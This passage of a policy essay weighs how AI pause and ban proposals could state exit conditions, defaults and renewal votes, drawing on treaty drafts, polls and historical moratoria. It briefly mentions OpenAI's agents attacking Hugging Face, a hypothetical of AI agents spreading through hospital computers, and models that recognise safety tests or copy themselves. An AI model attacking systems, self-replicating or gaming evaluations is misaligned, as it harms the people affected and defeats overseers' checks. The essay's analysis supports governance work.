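Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. But he also wants legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. For a company that couldn't show the improvement, this would be a conditional ban, and like any other it could become permanent. The regulator applying it would face no competitive pressure to lift it.

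### What separates the bans that ended from those that stayed?

Whether a temporary ban ends seems to depend more on the type of condition than on how precisely it is worded. Berg's letter was vaguer than the Wisconsin law, yet it led to a decision within months. The people in charge of the DNA moratorium and the funding pause could choose to meet the conditions, scientists by agreeing on precautions and officials by adopting a policy. The California and Wisconsin laws depended on facts about the world that people who wanted permits could do little to change. The genetic tests are an exception, because 23andMe had to supply facts but could produce them in its own laboratory.

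Whether a ban ends also depends on who decides and what they lose by waiting, since it is easier to keep a ban that burdens someone else. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to get back to their experiments. The energy commission did not particularly want nuclear plants because Californians could get their electricity from other sources, and most members of the whaling commission had no whaling industry. Wisconsin repealed its ban after people who wanted mines won elections.

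Superintelligence would have more powerful backers than whaling did. The richest companies in the world and several armed forces want to build AI, which suggests that politicians would come under constant pressure to lift a ban. But they may feel less pressure from everyone else, because a ban on superintelligence alone would let people keep the AI they already used, and patients whom a superintelligence might have cured would never know it.

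These explanations come from very few cases. Six of the seven bans in the table had no fixed length (the German shutdown was to last three months), and three of those six ended more or less as intended. Even if the six were a random sample of all conditional bans in history, the 95% confidence interval for the share that end as intended would run from about 12% to 88%. They aren't a random sample, because Barnett chose examples that fitted his two categories and the others are included because people still argue about them. A moratorium that ended quietly after a year leaves few traces, so any list of this kind probably contains too many bans that stayed in place. Campaigners for scientific pauses also select their examples, and often cite Asilomar.

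The cases are more useful for comparing proposals than for estimating how often bans end. The pause in Sanders and Casar's September bill is much like the gain-of-function pause, since it would end when officials had hired staff and written rules. I would not expect it to last decades, though it could easily last years longer than planned. The 2025 statement is closer to the whaling moratorium, because ending its ban would depend on a scientific judgement and then on the consent of people, some of whom object to the whole enterprise on principle. If its drafters gave that decision to a body that needs a three-quarters majority, they should expect scientists to resign from it.

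## Does stating an exit condition make a campaign more credible?

The 2025 statement included conditions for ending its ban, and this put off at least one reader, Dean Ball. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the exit clause was a concession to people like Ball, but it was the part Ball objected to, and he would not have spoken out against an explicitly permanent ban.

Kokotajlo took the exit condition as a sign that the campaigners could be satisfied, while Ball took it as a description of a policy. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense for a plain statement of values. Nobody expects abolitionists to say what evidence would justify bringing slavery back. But once campaigners add a condition, people ask who will test it and how, and campaigners who have no answer may look worse than if they had left it out.

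Ball was guessing how he would have reacted to a statement nobody wrote, so his remark is weak evidence of how other people would react. Some people won't care about the condition at all. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects to Amodei's plan to slow AI down "whatever he chooses to call it", though it acknowledges that he opposes a blanket moratorium. A condition matters mainly to people who would support a temporary ban but not a permanent one, or the reverse.

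### Why would a condition make anyone more believable?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be open to being proved wrong by observation. Warnings about technology are more convincing if they meet the same standard. An article in The Blaze criticizes OpenAI for withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over worries about fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the article objects to making each stronger model an automatic excuse for more government control. A campaigner has a good answer to this if she has said in advance what would show that her fears no longer apply. OpenAI had an answer too, because it released the full GPT-2 that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

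Stating an exit condition makes a campaign more credible only if doing so is harder for an insincere campaign than for a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence explained the general point in 1973 with the example of job applicants. Employers can infer ability from a degree only if able people find degrees easier to get.

A specific exit condition can make a campaign more credible, but a vague one adds little because any campaign can promise to end a ban "when it is safe". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign would accept good evidence of safety. Suppose also that 60% of the campaigns that would accept such evidence publish a test that a developer could pass, while only 20% of the others do, because they fear that somebody will pass it. The listener should then raise the estimate to 75% if the campaign has published a test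 and lower it to 33% if it hasn't. But if 90% of both kinds of campaign promise to end the ban "when it is safe", hearing that promise should leave the estimate at 50%.

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to make a commitment credible. They can spend money up front, for example by moving troops to a border, or they can tie their own hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A campaign that states an exit condition is doing the second. In an experiment Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans thought worse of an imaginary president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had never made the threat, which suggests that breaking such a promise does hurt a leader's standing.

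No signatory of the 2025 statement promised to support lifting the ban once both conditions held, so a signatory could then demand a further condition without breaking a promise. Campaigners could commit themselves by promising to call publicly for an end to the ban if a named outside body found that the conditions held. They would also need an audience that would object if they broke that promise, and supporters who had wanted a permanent ban all along would welcome the reversal.

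### What do people conclude when the ending is missing?

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (June 2026), Jungpil Hahn criticized Anthropic for describing the pause button but not the exit criteria. Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, asked what alignment research would have to achieve, how well researchers would need to understand a model's internals, and who would check. Without answers, he wrote, a pause is "merely a deferral". He also wanted Anthropic's motives scrutinized more closely because it had filed for a stock market listing a few days before.

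Hahn somewhat overstated Anthropic's request. He wrote that it had called for a worldwide pause, but its post, as quoted by Scientific American, said only that it would be good for the world "to have the option" of one. People who propose the option of a pause have less need to say how it would end than people who want an immediate ban. But according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development if risks rise* (2026), Anthropic itself said that a meaningful pause would need rules on what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would oversee it. Hahn could therefore use the company's own words to show what was missing. Anthropic planned to meet policymakers, researchers and other companies in the following months.

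In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause campaign, writing that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He thought the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models were a "gold mine of insight". A campaign that names an exit condition answers his complaint by specifying what researchers should work on during the pause.

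Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement about how a pause would end as a barrier to a treaty. Governments are more willing to join an agreement that gives them a plausible way out, and more likely to break one that doesn't. Finke expects the main penalty for breaking the treaty to be a loss of reputation if nobody can shut down another country's AI development by force.

Under international law, a treaty that doesn't say how it ends is close to permanent by default. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets the members end a treaty if they all agree. But if the treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, a member generally can't withdraw unless the members meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. If neither exception applies, one government could legally keep all the others in by refusing to end the treaty.

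A condition for ending a pause can be credible even if it has nothing to do with safety evidence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing. In Fearon's terms, the lead the United States gave up by pausing would be a sunk cost. The condition for restarting would give China a reason to negotiate, because it couldn't expect the pause to continue without a deal. But the pause could end without AI having become any less dangerous.

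### Does the fire come before the stove?

Some people who want to stop AI think that questions about how a pause should end can wait. They argue that if your house is burning, you put out the fire first, then check for embers, look at the damage and find the cause before deciding whether to light the stove again. They also think that everyone should have a say in what follows a pause, and that the public needs time to learn enough about AI to take part.

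The comparison to a house fire is a good argument for people who already agree that AI is an emergency. Many of the people whom campaigners need to persuade suspect a danger but aren't sure, and some think there is none. They will want to know what campaigners plan to do with AI after it is paused. Putting out a fire also takes away little that a family would want to keep, whereas a long ban on AI might delay medicines that people need.

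The analogy also depends on the householder being able to relight the stove whenever he chooses. A legislature could repeal a ban it had passed, but a country that had signed a treaty with no exit clause might need the consent of every other signatory to end the pause. The people making that decision might also not be the ones who agreed to the pause.

Those who make this argument would put off the question of how a pause ends unless uncertainty about the answer was preventing a pause. If Finke is right that some people see this uncertainty as a barrier to a treaty, that exception already applies to campaigners who want one.

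The fire argument is much more persuasive for a short emergency pause. If AI agents were spreading through hospital computers, few people would want to discuss exit conditions before somebody cut the connection. A pause that expired after a few weeks would let governments postpone the argument until after they had acted. For a longer ban, Finke considers a two-stage agreement in which the limits would take effect immediately and the members would write the conditions for relaxing them while they were in force. The members could then see how the limits were affecting safety research before deciding what to require. But critics would have to trust the members to write a fair condition later, when some of them might prefer to have none.

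### Could a stated condition do harm?

Companies can try to game a published test. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that would be hard for a company such as Meta or xAI to game if it wanted to. He thinks the reports are useful only if companies respect the spirit of the exercise. He adds that Anthropic has one safety framework for complying with a Californian law and a separate policy of its own, which suggests to him that it will write one document for the law and another "for real" when it has to.

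Keeping the condition vague wouldn't remove this problem, because companies would lobby whoever had the power to interpret it. Campaigners could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret, as exam boards do. Publishing the standard early also lets independent researchers look for loopholes while a mistake would still do little harm.

Naming a test could also split the coalition. According to Mowshowitz's account of the 2025 argument, Ball said any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He has a point, since more than 32,000 people signed a sentence with no details, and some would surely have objected to a particular test or judge. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that about as many Americans would never allow superhuman AI as would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe. A campaign that leaned clearly towards either view might lose many who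 held the other.

But these groups want the same policy until somebody is close to passing the test. Campaigners can also keep the short statement for everyone and publish a separate, more detailed proposal for those willing to sign it. They would then have to make clear who had endorsed which version, because critics would quote whichever was easier to attack.

Someone may also change the condition later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. In June 2026, Futurism's *Anthropic Scared, Calls for Global Freeze on AI Advances* cited this as a reason to doubt that the company was sincere about a global pause. Futurism could do so only because the pledge was in writing. Nobody could have shown that Anthropic had gone back on a general statement about taking care. Campaigners who wrote down a test and later made it harder would face the same criticism, which is partly why writing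 it down would make them more believable.

Campaigners might sometimes have a good reason to change an exit condition. If the condition relied on a safety test, for example, and researchers discovered that models could recognise the test, campaigners would be foolish to keep accepting the results. They could say from the start what kind of discovery would justify a change and who would decide, so that people could tell a justified change from an excuse to prolong the pause.

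### What does a failed pause campaign leave behind?

Leicht thinks pause campaigners will probably fail and leave AI politics in a much worse state. He argues that moderate politicians want to promise both safety and growth, and that condemning the pause is the easiest way for them to show they aren't against technology. He points out that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours of its introduction, with words such as "idiocy". He fears that supporters of good policies will then have to defend them in a political fight instead of on their technical merits.

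Campaigners sometimes reply that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only when some moderates share the radicals' goals but want gentler means. He saw no such politicians in spring 2026, and expected moderates to borrow popular complaints about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

The data-centre bill listed many conditions for ending the moratorium, but the moderates still condemned it quickly. Most of the conditions had little to do with showing that AI was safe, so a narrower bill might have done better. But the speed of the response suggests that the moderates were reacting to the word "moratorium" and to who had proposed the bill. Careful drafting won't help much with politicians who gain by ignoring what a bill says.

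Amodei's September essay partly supports both sides. He was careful to write that pacing "does not mean halting model training", the kind of distancing Leicht expected from moderates. But he also asked for more time for safety to catch up, a milder form of the campaigners' main demand. He is a chief executive rather than a senator, and he attributed his change of mind to faster progress in AI and the attack on Hugging Face, without crediting the campaigners.

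A clear exit condition could be useful even if the campaign behind it failed. Leicht's own plan relies on independent organisations that assess AI companies, and those organisations will need standards for judging whether a model is safe enough. They could adopt a good test from a failed bill without adopting the ban. That would be harder if politicians associated the test with the pause.

### Would the public care about the wording?

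The polls described earlier can't show how much the wording of a proposal's ending affects support, because they differ in too many other ways. The Sanders and Casar bill, which includes a permanent ban, did better in Data for Progress's poll than a pause did in Politico's. But Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill with several parts, while Politico's poll asked adults about a general idea, so the results don't show that Americans prefer permanent bans.

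Support may depend more on the alternative offered than on the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for the same conditional ban was two-thirds lower when the alternative was mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation.

To isolate the effect of an exit condition, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to groups that read the same proposal with different last lines. One group could read that the ban on superintelligence was permanent, and another that it would last until there was broad scientific consensus and public support. A third could read that it would last until an independent agency found the yearly risk of catastrophe to be below a stated figure, and a fourth that it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it.

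The pollster would ask everyone whether they supported the ban, how long they expected it to last, and whether they thought its supporters would ever agree to lift it. The last two questions matter most for the charge that the ban is secretly permanent. If people who read the version with the scientific consensus condition expected the ban to last as long as people who read the permanent version did, the condition would have added nothing to the campaign's credibility. Half of each group could first read the critics' claim that nobody can meet the condition, which would show whether that claim is less persuasive when the condition is more precise.

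Detecting small differences would take a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the average level of support. If p is 60% and d is five percentage points, each group needs about 1,500 people, or 6,000 for all four, and the test with the critics' claim would need more. Someone should also run the experiment on people who work for legislators, because Ball's reaction suggests that policy specialists may respond differently from the public. But few of them would take part, and with 100 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

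### What would make Anthropic stop?

People can question the credibility of AI companies' stated conditions, just as critics question those of campaigners. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a trigger condition for one company rather than an exit condition for a ban.

In the promise, Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay, found no explanation of why Amodei thought AI could be built safely, or why he expected to notice if he was wrong and then stop. The promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, so an outsider could hardly ever show that the company had broken it. If its safety research went badly for ten years, its leaders could still sincerely say they expected to succeed in the eleventh. They would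 also be under great pressure to believe this, because Anthropic is worth around a trillion dollars and would lose much of that value by stopping.

In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should develop very advanced AI. It warned that the signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, which is a good reason to decide in advance what those signs would be.

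In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticised people who had called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*). This complaint makes sense only if some evidence would justify such actions. Campaigners could reasonably ask him for an example, such as a type of deception that his company's best methods repeatedly failed to remove, or a verdict from the independent evaluators it has let in.

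The capability limits in Amodei's proposed legislation are only slightly more definite. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes no specific thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. He also presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The delay to Anthropic's next model is easier to check because it has a date, but in January only Anthropic will judge whether it has done enough to continue. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

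The delay may also matter less than it seems to. Lifland reports that, in his group's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is testing a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

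Anthropic's past conduct is mixed evidence. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that in October, Amodei defended the company by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Both decisions were costly in Fearon's sense, because the company gave up sales before anyone could know whether it would benefit. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

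Mowshowitz repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei clarify his position by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. If Amodei said yes, his real objection would be that others might cheat, which better inspections could address. If he said no, as Mowshowitz expects, inspections wouldn't change his mind, and he would have to defend his belief that AI can be built safely.

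Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wants somebody to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic publicly backs it. In remarks that Common Dreams reported, he said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will go on opposing strong legislation, but he said he would start to see it as "a basically good actor again" if it put significant resources into passing such a bill.

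## How could a pause be written so that it is not a hidden ban?

Anyone who writes the strong bill that Bullock wants will have to decide how its restrictions end. One way to avoid the charge of a hidden ban is to propose a ban openly, as Sanders and Casar did. Campaigners who want a temporary ban need an exit condition, someone to judge whether it has been met, and a rule for what happens when governments can't agree whether to lift the ban.

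### What makes a good exit condition?

Finke proposes four standards for an exit condition in a treaty. The most important is accuracy, which means the condition is met once governments have dealt with the danger and not before, even if companies or opponents of AI try to game it. The second is preservation of sovereignty, which means a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. The third is verifiability, which means everyone can tell whether the condition is met and trusts the evidence. The least important is precedent, which means governments have successfully used a similar condition before.

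This order depends on assumptions about the governments involved. Finke supposes that they fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and expect it to make them much richer. Governments that expect large gains want an accurate condition because they lose more if a ban outlasts the danger. Frightened governments will accept more intrusion, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they let in international inspectors. Less frightened ones might put sovereignty first and accept a cruder condition.

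The table shows how Finke grades seven ways of ending or relaxing the restrictions.

| How the restrictions end | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
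| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness", which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, is the only entry with a high grade for accuracy. A fixed term gets a low accuracy grade because it ends whether or not AI has become safer. Withdrawal clauses do badly on verifiability because governments dispute one another's reasons for leaving. A global project does badly on sovereignty because it could become powerful compared with any single member.

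A pause with no condition for ending it does surprisingly well, with a better grade for accuracy than a fixed term. Finke reasons that the members could still end such a treaty by unanimous consent, which might show that the danger had fallen. But the whaling commission's members refused to lift a ban for reasons unrelated to whale numbers, so a refusal may be poor evidence that the danger remains. Finke also grades precedent inconsistently, as low in his text and medium in his table.

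Even if a treaty has no exit condition, a member may be able to leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, a government that had discussed this danger during the negotiations would struggle to call it unforeseen.

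Finke doesn't add up his grades. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and the standards are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order of importance, progress in preparedness scores 23 out of 30. A fixed term and no condition each score 19. The weights are arbitrary, but the scores show why someone might want to combine a fixed term with a condition about preparedness.

### What does Finke recommend?

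Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, the members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social upheaval and AI that escapes human control. The members would have to accept the proposals, which would guard against an organisation that is too strict or too lax. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

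He takes the idea of settling the details later from the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments committed mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he would impose the limits at once and postpone only the exit conditions.

Any member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a country outside the treaty bought enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. He would drop the clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

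Finke doesn't say explicitly what happens if the members agree on nothing. He writes that the treaty "should end after 5 years", which suggests that it would lapse. But he also says that members who can't settle on conditions "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". A government that wanted to keep the limits could argue that ending them also requires an agreement.

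If the members did accept a set of conditions, the limits would presumably stay until somebody met them, and Finke mentions no further expiry date. A treaty that began with a fixed term would then have become a conditional prohibition, and critics could again accuse it of being a permanent ban.

### What should happen if nobody agrees?

Suppose a treaty banning AI development has five members. When its term runs out, each member has a 70% chance of favouring resumption, independently of the others. If all five must agree to lift the ban, the chance that they lift it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five must agree to renew it, the chance that they renew it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Changing the default, meaning what happens when there is no agreement, therefore cuts the chance that the ban continues from 83% to 0.2%, even though the governments' opinions are the same.

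Clarifying the exit condition has a smaller effect than changing the default. If a clearer condition raised each member's probability of favouring resumption from 0.7 to 0.8, the chance of a unanimous vote to lift the ban would rise from 17% to 33%. Campaigners and critics argue mostly about the condition, but critics who fear a permanent ban should look first at the default.

The default matters this much only because the vote must be unanimous. If a simple majority decided, the ban would end 84% of the time under either default. Governments also influence one another, and if all five always voted the same way, the ban would end 70% of the time under either rule. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger treaties. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, which makes 33 members. Even if each had a 95% chance of favouring resumption, all 33 would agree only 18% of the time. If unanimity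 looks too unlikely, he suggests letting a chosen group of members decide.

Letting a ban lapse by default is dangerous if AI is still unsafe. Suppose each of the five members independently has a 70% chance of favouring renewal. If renewal must be unanimous, it succeeds only 17% of the time, and one reckless government can end the ban for everyone. A treaty could instead make renewal harder each time, requiring three votes at first, then four, then five. With the same probabilities, these votes would succeed 84%, 53% and 17% of the time. Governments that wanted to keep the ban would carry more of the burden of proof the longer it lasted.

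### Does the ban have to end all at once?

The limits could also rise in steps, as Finke expects. When a term ended, the limit on computation might rise tenfold unless the members voted to hold it. If the members had misjudged the danger, they would have allowed only somewhat stronger systems, and they could still stop before the next step.

A pause that is lifted in steps needs a default outcome for each step, just as a pause that ends all at once needs one. If each of ten steps required a vote with a 90% chance of passing, all ten would pass only 35% of the time, so the plan could stall partway even though each vote was likely to pass.

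A fixed limit on computation also loosens on its own as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit would after five years achieve what originally took 243 times as much computation. Raising the limit tenfold then would be like raising the original limit by a factor of about 2,400.

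A limit that loosens like this is hard to call a permanent ban on AI progress, but it also might not hold back dangerous systems for long. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the members would have to cut the limit to a third every year or restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI proposes.

### Could a law ban dangerous abilities instead?

A treaty might not need an exit condition if it banned only the abilities that make AI dangerous. Finke's examples are systems that can copy themselves without human help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's mental work. Few people would object to permanently banning AI that spreads itself across the internet, but permanently banning AI that could do most office work would forbid much of what the leading companies are trying to build.

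Finke calls this an unsolved problem. Nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that would withstand a developer determined to evade the rules, and governments would disagree about which valuable abilities to leave legal. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so regulators would also have to test the model once it already existed and could be stolen.

A law could combine the two approaches by choosing which training runs to inspect based on how much computation they use, and which to stop based on the model's abilities. MIRI's draft treaty includes something like this. If a monitored run produced worrying abilities or behaviour, the treaty's technical body could pause the run until it considered continuing safe. The draft sets no deadline for that decision, so even this small pause could last indefinitely.

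### Should a pause wait for a danger sign?

A pause with a trigger condition partly avoids the charge of being a hidden ban, because it does not begin unless a specified sign of danger appears. Supporters also expect such a pause to last longer once it starts, since visible evidence of danger would persuade more people to keep it. They can leave a margin for error by setting the trigger early, for example when a model completes some but not all of the steps needed to copy itself.

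*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Neither government would have to trust the other, but each would need enough confidence that the other was also restrained.

ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now, without waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti fairly implies that there has already been one. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no government imposed a pause, and none had agreed beforehand that such an attack would require one. A trigger written into law could have led to a pause. Scher and colleagues add that waiting lets AI chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres, which would make a later pause harder to enforce. Governments could reduce this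 problem by starting to track chips before any trigger is met.

Regulators would also have to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Suppose they test 20 harmless models a year, and the test wrongly flags 5% of them. They have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If a pause requires two independent tests to flag the same model, the chance falls to about 5%. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, only 81% will be flagged by both. A sensible compromise would be to start a pause of a few weeks after one positive test, and use a second test to help decide whether to extend it.

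Whatever starts the pause, the treaty still needs an exit condition and a default.

### What could go wrong with an expiry date?

Developers who expected a ban to lapse could spend its final years preparing to race. Finke thinks governments might have to tighten the limits to prevent this, and tighter limits would be harder to enforce. Raising the limits in steps would reduce the reward for preparing, because developers couldn't use their whole stockpile on the first day.

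A group of researchers proposed a more drastic answer in October 2026. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, some of them describe a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that run only approved models, and owners would gradually retire the old ones. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the group, calls this a "temporary but durable" stop of perhaps ten years.

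When a hardwired pause expired, developers would have few chips suitable for a sudden leap. But factories would need time to start making them again, so the pause would continue in practice after it legally ended. The group also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips, which might let researchers gather some of the evidence needed to end the pause.

Renewal votes would attract lobbyists because, as Finke points out, an expiry date gives them something to organise around. Any five-year term also includes an American presidential election, so the president who signed the treaty might not be the one who decided whether to renew it. But bans without an expiry date are political too. The treaty could require a technical report several months before each vote and require governments to explain their votes. Legislatures could vote on renewal separately,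 so that nobody could extend the ban by keeping a paragraph in a spending bill.

The most serious objection to a fixed-term pause is that the danger may outlast it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. They prefer a treaty that allows a long halt, because world leaders could later decide that a shorter one was acceptable. But under their draft, either the United States or China could block that decision. If each independently had a 70% chance of favouring an end to the halt, the chance that both would favour it is only 49%.

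People who think that premature superintelligence would kill everyone will probably accept those odds, but people who think the risk is tiny will not. The first group would lose far more if a ban ended too early than if it ended too late. Governments could make an early ending less dangerous by passing laws that still required a safety case for each large training run after the treaty lapsed. Critics would then have to watch that these laws didn't become a ban themselves.

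Governments could also agree in advance on the work to do during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during its current delay Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building stronger models to teams working on safety, security and monitoring, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Such figures show whether anyone is using the time, though they are no evidence that the next model will be safe. If treaty members had to report similar work, they would find it harder to justify renewing a pause in which nobody had done any.

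### What would MIRI's treaty and the 2025 statement need to add?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does badly on sovereignty because its authors designed it to be hard to escape. It has no end date. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice after extraordinary events, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force to stop it.

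MIRI's four suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions appear in its discussion of the treaty, not in the articles that governments would sign. The treaty would need to include these conditions and name someone to judge whether each has been met. It should also specify which test results would justify raising the limit on computation.

The draft treaty already requires a review conference every three years. That conference could publish a finding on each condition, and the limit could then rise by one step unless the United States or China objected and gave reasons. Either country could still block the increase, but it would have to defend that choice in public every three years. The drafters might resist this, because they want the treaty to withstand "short-term pressures to relax thresholds".

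The 2025 statement is only one sentence, so it needs more added to it. It would ban an ability rather than an amount of computation, so governments would need a test or a limit on training to tell when a developer was getting too close. The signatories could also add the missing promise to lift the ban. An independent body would report every five years, and if it found that both conditions held, the ban would end unless governments voted openly to renew it.

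This addition would answer much of the charge of drift, but not the charge that the condition can't be met. If the body never had enough evidence to decide, the ban would stay in place forever. To answer that charge too, the statement would have to require a vote to renew the ban even when the body was undecided. Some signatories, such as Johnnie Moore, who called building superintelligence immoral, might refuse to endorse a ban that could end by default. They could instead support the openly permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill.
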